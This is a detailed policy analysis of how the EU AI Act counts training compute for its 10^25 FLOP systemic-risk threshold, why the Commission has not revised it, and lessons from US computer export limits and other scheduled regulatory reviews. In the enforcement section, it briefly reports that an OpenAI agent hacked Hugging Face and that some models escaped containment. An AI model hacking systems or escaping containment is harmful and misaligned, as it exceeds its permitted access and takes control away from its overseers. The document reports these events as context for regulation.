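Chips can work with shorter, less precise numbers, and halving the length of the numbers typically doubles the operations a chip performs per second. All three sets of rules count an operation on short numbers the same as one on long numbers. Erben and colleagues report that models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at either precision.

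A regulator who weighted operations by bit length would considerably change which models the law covers. If an 8-bit operation counted as half a 16-bit one, a model trained with 1.6 × 10^25 8-bit operations would count as using 8 × 10^24 and fall below the European threshold.

More extreme methods, such as BitNet, are harder to handle. BitNet models replace most multiplications with much simpler operations, and Erben and colleagues suggest that the usual formula of 6ND could shrink to as little as 0.16ND for these models. A model with 10^26 operations under the standard formula would then have fewer than 3 × 10^24. But they derived the smaller figure from the energy each operation uses, not from a count of operations. Adopting it would amount to weighting operations by precision, which they otherwise reject.

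### Building on another company's model

Many developers start from an open model and train it further. The European Commission treats such a developer as the provider of a new model if the extra training takes more than a third of the original model's compute. It chose a relative measure because putting the same data through a larger model takes more compute.

An earlier draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), set the limit at a third of the legal threshold instead. A company that used 5 × 10^24 operations to modify a model trained with 3 × 10^25 would have had the full systemic-risk duties under that April draft, because the limit was about 3.3 × 10^24. Under the July rules it has none of those duties, because the limit is a third of the original model's compute, or 10^25. The Commission changed the law's reach in three months without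 changing the 10^25 threshold.

If the company doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the July rules use a third of the threshold instead, and the company does have the duties. A developer of an open model can therefore spare its users some obligations by publishing the model's training compute.

The final rules also seem to leave a small gap that the AI Office had covered. Suppose the original model took 8 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the extra training is less than a third of the original, so the second company doesn't count as a provider. The draft added the two amounts together, so it would have covered this company if the company could reasonably be expected to know the original figure.

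Combining several models raises a similar problem. If a developer merges ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one mixture-of-experts model, the total under the Commission's rules is 10^26. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, because merging usually adds much less ability than the sum suggests. Their total would be 10^25, which is not above the European threshold. They concede that a company could hide compute this way, though they know of no evidence that any has.

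### Two ways to measure the total

Once a developer knows what to count, it can estimate compute from its chips and their running time (the hardware-based method) or from its model, usually with the 6ND formula (the parameter-based method).

The AI Office compared the parameter formula with a hardware-based estimate for a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 1.98 × 10^22 operations. Training took about 35,000 A100 chip-hours at 56% of top speed, which gives about 2.1 × 10^22. The results differ by about 7%. The gap is usually larger, but Erben and colleagues cite earlier work that found a difference of at most about twofold, even when researchers had to guess some of the inputs.

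They mainly recommend the hardware method for regulators, since it works for any training technique and reveals less about a model's design. But it counts everything the chips did, so if the rules exclude one technique, a developer can't subtract that technique's compute unless it ran on separate chips or at a separate time. The parameter method can assign operations to each stage, but an auditor needs details of the model and its data to check them. Rules with many exceptions therefore push developers towards the parameter method, which is harder for outsiders to verify.

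The European Commission lets providers choose any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. If the provider of the student model in the example reported 9 × 10^24, the actual compute could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. The draft was stricter about shortcuts, which it presumed valid only if they changed the result by less than 5%, the figure also used in the Forum's brief.

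Erben and colleagues would instead require both methods and average the results, which makes it harder to pick whichever method is more convenient. The type of average can determine whether a model exceeds the AI Act's threshold. Suppose the hardware method gives 1.2 × 10^25 and the parameter method gives that figure divided by 1.4, or about 8.6 × 10^24. The geometric mean, which they recommend in the body of their study, is about 1.01 × 10^25 and puts the model above the threshold. The harmonic mean, which they recommend in the annex, is exactly 10^25 and does not, because a model must exceed 10^25 to cross the threshold.

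### Counting money

Setting a cost threshold requires the same decisions and several more. Erben and colleagues note that there is no standard method for calculating cost and that it is unclear whether to include salaries and experiments. Suppose a developer spends $60 million on a final training run, $50 million on experiments and $40 million on staff. Its cost is $60 million if the rule counts only the final run, $110 million if it also counts experiments, and $150 million if it counts all three. Only the first figure is below a $100 million threshold.

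Some spending counts towards cost but not compute. A company that pays experts $20 million to write training examples adds nothing to its compute total, while one that generates similar examples with a model may add a lot. A cost rule can treat the two companies more evenly, but it has to set a price for computing on chips the company already owns.

### Whether the Commission has revised its rules

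The European Commission can change its rules for counting compute more easily than it can change the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Amending the threshold takes a delegated act, but the counting rules are in guidelines that give the Commission's own interpretation of the AI Act, so it can amend or withdraw them itself. The guidelines don't bind providers, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

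The guidelines commit the European Commission to a review "as soon as it becomes necessary", in light of practical experience, court rulings and changes in technology. As with the threshold, it has no deadline for deciding. In late August 2026 the Commission's website still had the original July 2025 text, with no sign of a revision.

A revision could affect many companies with little warning. If the Commission started counting the compute used to train teacher models, it could bring more models into the systemic-risk class than halving the threshold would, and neither Parliament nor the Council could veto the change. The text of the Act does set some limits. For instance, the Commission would struggle to exclude synthetic data altogether, since the recital names it.

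### Revising the rules often

New techniques can quickly open gaps in the counting rules. Erben and colleagues warn that new training methods can appear in less than a year, and that every definition gives developers a reason to build models that comply with it but defeat its purpose. For example, if the rules don't count the training of teacher models, companies have more reason to distil. If a regulator waits three years to respond, most leading models may fall into the gap by then. This is a stronger argument for revising the counting rules than for revising the threshold, because regulators can roughly predict growth in training runs but not new techniques.

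Frequent changes to the counting rules make it hard to compare models over time. If a regulator began counting teacher models' compute in full, the student model's total would rise 5.4-fold, from 9 × 10^24 to 4.9 × 10^25, with no additional training. That is slightly more than a year's growth on the long-run trend. Anyone who used the reported totals to update the threshold would mistake the rule change for rapid growth in compute.

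Companies would also have to rebuild their records. A developer that had no reason to log its rejected samples in 2025 couldn't say in 2027 how many there were. Its release plans might also fail. Erben and colleagues describe a provider that uses a technique outside the current definition and plans its release assuming it has no systemic-risk duties. If the definition changes between training and release, the provider has to reconsider the release and whether the model still serves its purpose.

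A regulator could avoid much of this by applying new rules only to models whose pre-training starts after the change. It could also write broad rules that need fewer changes. Erben and colleagues would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. A new technique that meets either condition would count without a rule change. The Commission's general rule works similarly and comes with a list of exclusions, which the Commission says may change.

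Broad rules leave developers less certain about borderline techniques, so a regulator would still need to publish new examples fairly often. Publishing examples is much less disruptive than changing the rule. A company can usually adapt to an example that confirms what it already suspected, but a reversal on whether teacher models or synthetic data count toward a threshold could immediately change its legal position.

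### Itemised reports

Regulators could make revisions easier by asking for a breakdown instead of a single total. Providers that notify the European Commission now have to give the amount of compute to two significant figures and describe how they estimated it. Nobody can work out from a figure like "2.3 × 10^25" what the total would be under different rules.

An itemised report would have separate lines for pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, synthetic data, teacher models, reward models and discarded runs, including those that don't currently count. Suppose the company in the example also used 2 × 10^24 on discarded runs. A regulator considering whether to count them could add that line to the 9 × 10^24 and see that the model would cross the threshold. It could do the same for every other model on file to find out how many a new rule would cover before adopting it. It could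 also recalculate old totals so that the figures for 2025 and 2028 followed the same rules.

But companies below the threshold don't have to file anything, so the regulator would have no reports on models that a wider rule might add, including the one in the example. It would only have reports on models already covered, some of which a narrower rule might exempt. The regulator could fix this by requiring a short report, with no other duties, starting at a lower level such as 3 × 10^24.

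A breakdown also reveals much about how a company trains its models, so regulators would have to keep it confidential. It can't cover techniques nobody thought to list, and a company would still need a rule for dividing a teacher model's compute among its students. Grouping small items would save work, but the groups would have to be small. If the company in the example could group items worth up to 20% of its total, that group could contain 1.8 × 10^24 operations, more than the gap between its model's compute and the threshold.

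## How regulators have updated thresholds so far

Itemised reports would help regulators only if they carried out their reviews. The case for reviewing thresholds every few months assumes that a public body can keep to such a schedule. The European Commission has been able to change the EU's compute threshold since August 2024 but hasn't done so. The US government, which limited exports of fast computers for much longer, changed its limit seven times between 1993 and January 2002.

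### The EU's power to change its threshold

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary", but the Commission decides when an amendment is necessary. It can use the same power to add benchmarks and indicators, so it could supplement the compute threshold with another measure without changing the 10^25 figure.

The European Commission has said that it would use this power to keep singling out the most advanced models, and that it could either adjust the number or introduce additional thresholds. It therefore wants the threshold to follow the leading models rather than stay tied to a fixed level of capability.

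The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to check every year whether to change Annex III, the list of high-risk uses of AI. The Commission has no such duty for the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although that number will probably go out of date faster than the list.

*Chapter XI* of the EU AI Act sets out the steps for changing the threshold. The Commission first consults experts chosen by each member state. After adopting a delegated act, it notifies Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can block the act within three months or extend that period by another three. The act can take effect sooner only if both tell the Commission that they won't object. Neither can amend the act, so if the Commission chose 10^26 and Parliament preferred 5 × 10^25, Parliament would have to block the act and hope the Commission adopted a new one with the lower figure.

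If the Commission adopted a new threshold on 1 January 2027, it would take effect around the start of April, or the start of July if Parliament or the Council asked for more time. If the Commission changed the threshold every six months, it could be adopting a new one just as the previous one took effect.

### Requests for a higher threshold

France asked for a new threshold before the rules for model providers had begun to apply. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, describe a French government document dated 20 January 2025. In it, France asked the Commission to update the threshold, along with the criteria and indicators for the systemic-risk class, by 2 August 2025. France also called for a pause in new legislation. The two requests were compatible because a delegated act can change the threshold without reopening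 the Act.

The timetable was hardly realistic. The Commission would have had to adopt a new threshold by 2 February, 13 days after the date on the document, to be sure of having it in force by 2 August. If neither Parliament nor the Council had asked for more time, the Commission would have had until 2 May to count the models, choose a threshold and consult national experts.

By July, Germany was also pressing for a change. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that both governments wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and a way to rebut the presumption that a model poses a systemic risk. Much of the pressure therefore came from governments with a commercial interest in narrowing the law. They could still be right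 that the threshold should be higher, but companies and their governments would probably apply similar pressure at every scheduled review.

The Commission intended to brief member states on the threshold in September, at a meeting of the European AI Board, where national governments coordinate their work on the Act. It preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider plans to simplify EU digital law. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back*, reports that the meeting then moved from 18 September to 24 October, apparently because of delays to an AI strategy for industry and to the setting up of national authorities. The move delayed the threshold briefing by five weeks, although neither apparent reason concerned compute.

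In October the JRC study recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, roughly what France and Germany had requested. The JRC is the Commission's own research centre, but the Commission still didn't propose a change.

An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed the review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, including fines, was at the top of the list. The Commission gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority, and it was unclear whether it would get to them in 2026.

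France had asked for both a higher threshold and updated criteria for covering dangerous models that fall below it. If the Commission raised the threshold before updating the criteria, it would rely more on the existing criteria to cover those models.

In April, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months, and the Commission still hadn't promised an update. The Commission would normally have had to adopt a new threshold by 2 May for it to apply when enforcement began on 2 August.

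### An amendment that left the threshold alone

The EU amended the AI Act that summer. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, lists the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and gives 29 May as the date the institutions adopted it. The signed text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), instead records Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and a signature on 8 July.

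The regulation leaves Article 51 unchanged and replaces parts of Article 97 only to give the Commission additional powers. The Commission can still change the compute threshold, and the three-month objection period remains.

Article 97 gives the Commission this power for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on the power by around the end of October 2028, at least nine months before the five years end. The power then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time. Articles 51 and 97 set no other fixed due date, and the 2028 report concerns the Commission's power, not whether 10^25 is still the right threshold.

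Legislators did not set a new threshold in the amending regulation, though they could have. The institutions negotiated and passed that regulation less than eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. A delegated act is simpler, since it needs only a Commission decision and no objection from Parliament or the Council. The time needed to change the threshold therefore can't explain why it has stayed the same for more than two years.

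The lack of a deadline probably explains more. The Commission had asked European standards bodies to deliver technical standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, but they missed that date and a second one in August 2025. The European Parliament cites these delays as one reason legislators postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from August 2026. One of the standards appeared in October 2026.

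A deadline doesn't guarantee that work will be done on time, but it makes a delay obvious. When the standards bodies missed theirs, legislators had to respond before companies faced rules they couldn't easily follow. The Commission has no date for reviewing the threshold, so it can postpone a review indefinitely without missing a deadline.

### Enforcement with the old number

The Commission began enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026 with the 10^25 threshold still in place. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A rough extrapolation from mid-2025 suggests that nearly 70 models are now above the threshold, which would be about two for each member of the unit. Under the amending regulation, the AI Office is to have "adequate resources", subject to the EU's normal budget process.

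A higher threshold would have reduced the workload, but it would have been awkward to announce that summer. Days before enforcement began, an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commission would have had to explain why it was exempting models from its strictest rules while the risks were in the news.

Since then, the AI Office has been busy with enforcement. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after its new powers took effect. The Scientific Panel, which could advise on a new threshold, has existed only since June. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment.

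On 23 November the panel discussed evaluations, cyber risks, manipulation, weapons risks and loss of control. The published account doesn't mention the compute threshold, but the AI Office invited members to suggest topics for later work.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the AI Board's meeting of 18 November and doesn't mention the threshold either. The Board's next meeting should be in early March 2027. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a draft delegated act.

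The newsletter also describes an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers report, including their compute use. A threshold review would need this capacity too, because the Commission can't reliably count the models above 10^25 FLOP if it can't check companies' figures.

The delay may have helped the EU avoid a mistake. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26 when the JRC study came out, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would have been below it, judging by the company's December disclosure. The Commission would then have had to bring each one under the rules individually.

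This was luck, since Anthropic hadn't yet published those figures. If a scheduled review had kept the threshold at 10^25, companies would also have known how long it was likely to last.

### US limits on computer exports

American limits on computer exports are a much longer test of whether a government can keep a threshold up to date. Companies needed a licence to sell computers above a set speed to certain countries, because such machines also have military uses. The government measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Most of the argument was about tier 3, which included China, India and Russia.

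In *Export Controls* (2002), the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) counted seven changes to the US export limit on computer performance from 1993 to January 2002. Together they raised the limit nearly a thousandfold, which implies that it started at about 190 to 200 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second).

The table shows the tier 3 limits from 1996, based on GAO's reports and the Presidents' announcements. The last column uses the limit for military buyers wherever there were two.

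| Date of change or announcement | Limit for tier 3 countries | Time since the previous change | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | About two years | 1.3-fold |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | 3 years 6 months | 3.3-fold |
| February 2000 | 12,500 military, 20,000 civilian | 7 months | 1.9-fold |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | 6 months | 2.2-fold |
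| January 2001 | 85,000 | 5 months | 3.0-fold |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 12 months | 2.2-fold |
| February 2006 | 0.75 Weighted TeraFLOPS | 4 years 1 month | Units not comparable |

In July 1999, President Clinton asked his advisers for recommendations every six months. The limit had by then been the same for three and a half years. The next three changes came at intervals of seven, six and five months, which is good evidence that a government can keep to a six-month schedule, at least for a year and a half.

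The limit for military buyers rose more than 40-fold in those 18 months. The rise from 2,000 to 85,000 MTOPS began with the July 1999 announcement, although The Register (2001) places all of it in Clinton's last year in office. The total increase over the six years to January 2002 averaged about 2.1-fold a year, but exporters saw no change for a long period and then five changes in 30 months.

Clinton's schedule ended with his presidency. It had been an instruction to his own staff, so his successor was free to drop it. The Bush administration made its first change after a year and its second four years later. An industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, prompted the first change by writing to the government in August 2001.

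Quick changes were possible partly because the President could start one without new legislation, and partly because every change in the table up to 2002 loosened the rules. Exporters welcomed the increases, and nobody had to take on a new duty. An AI regulator might find it similarly easy to raise its threshold, but this history provides little evidence about how quickly a regulator could lower one.

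### Reports to Congress

Congress tried to make Presidents justify each increase. Under the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, the President has to send Congress a report covering three subjects:

- how far other countries already sell computers between the old and new limits
- all the military uses such computers could have
- how those uses would affect US national security

GAO then has to assess the President's case. The law could also delay a change, as it did in 1999, when there was a six-month wait. But GAO records that the August 2000 increase to 28,000 MTOPS took effect immediately.

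GAO repeatedly found the justifications inadequate, and its doubts went back to the 1996 increase. Its testimony *Export Controls* (1998) found two significant limitations in the Stanford University study the government had relied on. According to a summary of the testimony, tier 3 countries couldn't freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. American manufacturers also reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in those countries.

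GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) was just as critical of the January 2001 increase. The President's report recognised that other countries could increasingly get the same computing power by linking smaller machines. But it didn't cover all the significant military uses of faster computers or assess how those uses would affect national security.

The best-documented failure is the increase to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002. The President's report predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, which would run at close to that speed, would be widely available by early 2002, and it named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted the companies and found that only Unisys was producing such a server by May. Others didn't plan to until 2003 or later, and some had no plans to, because they saw too little software and demand for such servers.

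The prediction had come from industry representatives, who told Defense Department officials that these servers would sell in large numbers in early 2002 and that foreign competitors would take the market if the limit didn't rise. The Commerce Department looked at the companies' websites but did no formal study of foreign supply. Its officials told GAO this was because the industry had made its case informally. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by basing next year's threshold on companies' forecasts of their own training runs.

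The error GAO found was modest for a forecast about computers. The limit had been rising two- or threefold at a time, so a number that was a year too early was off by roughly one increase. The lack of any serious analysis of military uses was a bigger failure, since national security was the reason for the limit.

Government departments disagreed about whether the limit still worked. The State Department accepted several of GAO's criticisms but argued that nobody could effectively control fast computers any longer, because countries could link slower ones together. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that linked machines were less capable than a single fast computer.

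The government should have asked whether to keep the limit at all if the State Department was right, and had less reason to raise it if the Defense Department was. The President's report left out the State Department's argument, so Congress received a new limit without the most important debate about it.

GAO had made similar recommendations before, and the departments hadn't followed them. In 2002 it suggested that Congress require full compliance with the law before any further change to the limit. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the President's next report also didn't fully address all three subjects. Presidents kept changing the limit even when their reports didn't meet the legal requirements.

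The experience suggests that officials can set a new threshold every six months much more easily than they can gather the evidence for it. Congress could require a report, but the requirement didn't give the departments the time or motivation to do the analysis. Regulators who had to review an AI threshold twice a year would need enough staff to gather evidence continuously, or they might also end up relying on what companies told them.

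### Five years to change the unit

The government was much slower to change the threshold's unit than its value. GAO had called the MTOPS measure outdated by January 2001, and in 2002 it repeated that officials and industry agreed. The government still used MTOPS for the 2002 increase and didn't replace it until February 2006.

The new unit, Weighted TeraFLOPS, counts trillions of floating-point operations per second and weights them by processor type. The ratio between the old and new units depends on the computer's design, so nobody can tell from the numbers 190,000 and 0.75 alone whether the limit went up or down. Changing the rules for counting AI training compute could make old and new thresholds similarly hard to compare.

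Coordinating with other countries can also slow changes. The United States normally agreed on new computer limits through the Wassenaar Arrangement, then a voluntary forum of 33 countries. In January 2002, the United States raised its limit without the forum's consensus. State Department officials told GAO that this could make it harder to reach agreement on other export controls.

### Two federal rules withdrawn before an update

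President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set temporary thresholds for reporting models and computing clusters. These applied until the Secretary of Commerce defined which models and clusters companies had to report. The order also required the Secretary to update those definitions regularly as needed.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that kept the 10^26 figure and would have required quarterly reports. It hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the first update never happened. California and New York later wrote the temporary 10^26 figure into their statutes.

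The AI diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department published that same January, would have updated more automatically. It would have required licences to export advanced AI chips to most countries. It would also have controlled exports of the private parameters of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. But it exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so the controls would have covered fewer closed models as open models improved.

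This resembles a relative threshold, except that it compares models with the most powerful open model instead of the largest training run. That makes sense because a government gains little by restricting a model that is weaker than one anybody can download. But officials would have had to decide which open model was the most powerful, and they might have chosen the wrong one if they had looked only at total compute.

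The rule also set limits in advance on how much computing power some approved companies could install in each country. These limits were to rise through 2027, so companies could have planned around the increases without waiting for a review.

None of this was ever tested, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The executive order had lasted less than 15 months and the diffusion rule about four. The executive branch had issued both without Congress and could withdraw them just as easily after an election. A new European Commission could propose a different threshold by delegated act, but removing the EU's threshold altogether would require Parliament and the Council to pass new legislation.

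## How often to review: accuracy against stability

The EU's threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP, so companies have at least known which number to plan around. Bertuzzi called the ageing threshold an early test of whether the AI Act can adapt and still be predictable. Each change to a threshold burdens companies and officials, but an unchanged threshold becomes less accurate every month, and that loss of accuracy is easier to calculate than the burden of a change.

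### How far an outdated threshold drifts

Suppose a regulator wants its threshold to keep its distance from the largest training runs, which grow by a factor g each year. It changes the threshold every I years, and each new number takes effect d years after the regulator stops collecting evidence. By its last day in force, the threshold is too low by a factor of:

g^(I + d)

The table uses 4.5-fold growth, close to the long-run trend. Each entry is the largest factor by which the threshold is wrong. In the last two columns, the regulator projects 4.5-fold growth and sets a threshold that should be right halfway through the period.

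| Time between changes | No delay | Six months' delay | Six months' delay, with projection | Same projection, but runs only double each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 2.1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 4.5 | 9.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

With a six-month delay and no projection, even quarterly reviews leave the threshold at about a third of what it should be. A regulator could match that accuracy with half as many reviews by reviewing every six months and cutting the delay to three months.

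Delay matters even more for the average age of the evidence. The evidence behind a threshold is d years old when the threshold takes effect and d + I years old when it expires, so its average age is d + I/2. An extra month of delay adds twice as much to this average as an extra month between reviews. The evidence is seven months old on average if reviews are yearly and take effect after one month, but 13.5 months old if they are quarterly and take effect after a year.

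Estimates of a model's compute can also be off by a factor of two, which is more than compute grows in a quarter. Thresholds still need updating, because measurement errors make some estimates too high and others too low, while growth raises compute across the whole field. But if a regulator raises its threshold 1.5-fold, many of the models that change status will be ones it already couldn't confidently place on either side.

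Projecting growth improves accuracy more than reviewing more often does. If the forecast is right, a yearly threshold is never off by more than a factor of about 2.1. If growth slows to twofold a year and the regulator doesn't notice, a semiannual threshold is at most 2.2 times too high, while without a projection it would have been at most 2.0 times too low. A bad forecast therefore makes the worst error only slightly larger, but it leaves the threshold too high instead of too low, which exempts models that might be dangerous.

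A threshold meant to track a fixed level of capability probably becomes outdated more slowly. If the compute needed for that capability shrinks 2.8-fold a year, a fixed threshold is about 1.7 times too high after six months, and 2.8 times too high if the update is delayed another six months.

### What a change costs

Erben and colleagues estimate that companies plan the infrastructure for large training runs 3 to 12 months before training begins and design the architecture 1 to 3 months before. The run typically takes 2 to 6 months, so a project lasts roughly 5 to 18 months from planning to a trained model. If the threshold changed every quarter, it would change two to six times during a typical project.

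*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a handful of companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. This limits the total burden of frequent threshold changes, but also their benefit, because a threshold updated quarterly would change more often than these companies decide on a new run.

As with formulas, raising the threshold disrupts companies less than lowering it. A company that no longer has duties still has the results of any evaluations it paid for. One that comes under the law halfway through a training run suddenly needs evaluators, documentation and better security, and it can't undo the months when the model was less well protected.

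Instability can also harm the people a rule protects, as Bennear and Wiener (2021) point out in *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation*, a draft report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. For example, a hospital that chose a model partly because its developer had to report serious incidents would lose that protection if the threshold were raised and no longer covered the model.

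Reviews also take up officials' time. If each one occupied four people for six months, quarterly reviews would take eight person-years of work a year, semiannual reviews four, and yearly reviews two. Eight person-years is 22% of the annual capacity of a 36-person unit, the size of the Commission's evaluation team when enforcement began, and would leave the unit less time to test models. Bennear and Wiener add that agencies can be reluctant to question their own earlier decisions in public.

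Frequent reviews have a political advantage that partly offsets these drawbacks. Companies and campaigners may accept an imperfect rule more readily if they know they can contest it again soon. But companies may also put off complying if they expect the next review to exempt them.

Bennear and Wiener conclude that reviews should be more frequent when conditions change quickly and less frequent when reviews are expensive or disruptive. A simple model makes the relationship clearer. Let K be the full cost of one review and change, r the natural logarithm of g, and c the yearly harm from each unit of drift, measured on the same logarithmic scale. Ignoring projections, the yearly cost is:

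K/I + c × r × (d + I/2)

The interval that makes this as small as possible is:

I = √(2K ÷ (c × r))

If each change cost four times as much, the best interval would double. If growth slowed from 4.5-fold to twofold a year, the best interval would lengthen by about half, for example from six months to nearly nine. The delay d doesn't affect the best interval, but it adds to the cost of any schedule, so shortening it is worthwhile however often the regulator holds reviews. A legislator can't use the model to choose between three months and twelve, because nobody has measured K or c for an AI threshold and the model assumes that all changes are equally disruptive.

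### Timing runs and announcements

Erben and colleagues warn that a predictable schedule lets companies plan their development around it. Suppose a regulator has announced that the threshold will rise from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 operations on 1 July. A company that expects to finish a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations in mid-June can wait two weeks and avoid the duties.

A company would rarely wait several months for the threshold to rise, because its rivals would be selling better models in the meantime. More frequent changes shorten the wait, but each change exempts fewer models. On a yearly schedule, the threshold rises 4.5-fold at once, so more companies could gain from waiting, though most would have to wait longer.

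If the regulator applied the threshold in force when training starts, companies would no longer benefit from finishing late. They might instead delay the start, or describe the early weeks of a run as an experiment. Delaying is less attractive if it leaves expensive chips idle, and the regulator could count the early weeks if the final model included their results.

Companies can also time their disclosures, as they could under a formula, for example by announcing a very large run just before the regulator stops collecting evidence. Continuous assessment doesn't solve this. Erben and colleagues note that a company could influence a permanent regulator by revealing a capability it never intends to release. A regulator that used verified figures from the whole period, rather than the latest announcements, would be harder to manipulate but slower to respond to genuine news.

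### Ways to make changes less disruptive

Erben and colleagues suggest non-binding projections, which would give companies a number to plan with, but the actual threshold could still fall below the projection. A regulator could go further and promise that the threshold won't fall below a stated level for the next 18 months, which is long enough for even the slowest project in Erben and colleagues' timeline. The regulator would then need another way to deal with a dangerous model below the threshold, such as the European Commission's power over individual models.

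Notice periods help companies prepare, but they add to the delay. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, each month of notice makes the threshold about 13% more out of date. Companies mainly need notice when a threshold is lowered, because that gives them new duties. A law could therefore let increases take effect immediately and require several months' notice of decreases. In the EU, the three-month objection period acts as notice, but it delays changes in both directions.

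A transition rule protects training runs already under way but leaves some models under the old threshold for longer. Suppose a threshold falls from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 on 1 July, but the old threshold still applies to runs that companies have already started. A company that begins a six-month run of 8 × 10^25 on 30 June would be exempt, even though it finished its model in December. Other companies would probably hurry to start runs before the deadline. The regulator could limit the exemption to duties that apply during training and still require evaluations before release.

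Minimum gaps between changes make a threshold more stable but prolong mistakes. If a regulator overestimated growth and set a threshold three times too high, a one-year gap would keep it there for a year. An emergency power would let the regulator act sooner, but companies would then worry about what counts as an emergency. A legislature could reduce that worry by defining an emergency narrowly, for instance as a case where a model below the threshold matches covered models on the regulator's own dangerous-capability tests. It could also make the emergency threshold expire after six months unless the regulator confirmed it through the normal procedure.

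Sometimes the regulator can leave the threshold alone and correct individual cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant exemptions quickly. They could then exempt a harmless model without exempting every other model of the same size. This would require skilled staff, and companies would have good reason to complain if a rival got an exemption that they didn't. Exemptions also do nothing about dangerous models below the threshold.

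Regulators can also monitor the field continuously but change the threshold only when it has drifted too far. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a similar approach by one AI developer, which promises to evaluate its models every three months or when performance increases sixfold, whichever comes first. The paper criticises the developer for not defining performance well enough. The trigger is also poorly matched to the interval. At 4.5-fold growth a year, training compute takes about 14 months to increase sixfold, so if performance grew at the same rate, the quarterly evaluation would always come first.

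A legal trigger would have to be more sensitive. A twofold change in the largest training runs would be a reasonable choice, because a smaller change could be measurement error.

### Which scheduled reviews happen

Researchers have studied how well governments keep promises to review their rules in other fields, especially health, safety and the environment. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American programmes that both committed in advance to re-examine a rule and made a systematic effort to gather new evidence. Only five of the 32 candidates they collected qualified. These cover air quality, transport safety (mainly aviation), drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

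More than half of the candidates failed an easier test of whether the agency had carried out its plan and substantively changed its rules. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues couldn't confirm that any of those reviews had taken place. Their survey was exploratory, so some reviews may have happened without leaving a clear record, but the result is still poor for agencies that had published a schedule.

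Bennear and Wiener later examined American laws and interviewed staff at several agencies. The table draws on both studies.

| Subject of review | Intended interval | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Air quality standards | 5 years | Reviews take place, often late and sometimes only after a lawsuit |
| Toxic air pollutants | 8 years | The agency has often missed its deadlines |
| Farm programmes | 5 years | Renewal often takes 6 or 7 years |
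| Transport rules | 10 years | Staff shortages sometimes delay reviews |
| Workplace safety rules that affect small businesses | 10 years | By 2021 the agency was still working through first reviews |
| Human nutrition standards | About 5 years | Reviews became irregular after the programme lost its core funding |

*Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (Bennear and Wiener, The Regulatory Review, 2021) reports that agencies are more likely to act on a statutory requirement to review "every X years" than on one to review "periodically". People outside the agency can sometimes go to court when it misses a definite deadline. But Congress may set firm dates mainly for programmes it cares about and funds well, so the dates may explain only part of the difference. Even so, the finding is a bad sign for the EU AI Act's "when necessary", which is vaguer than "periodically".

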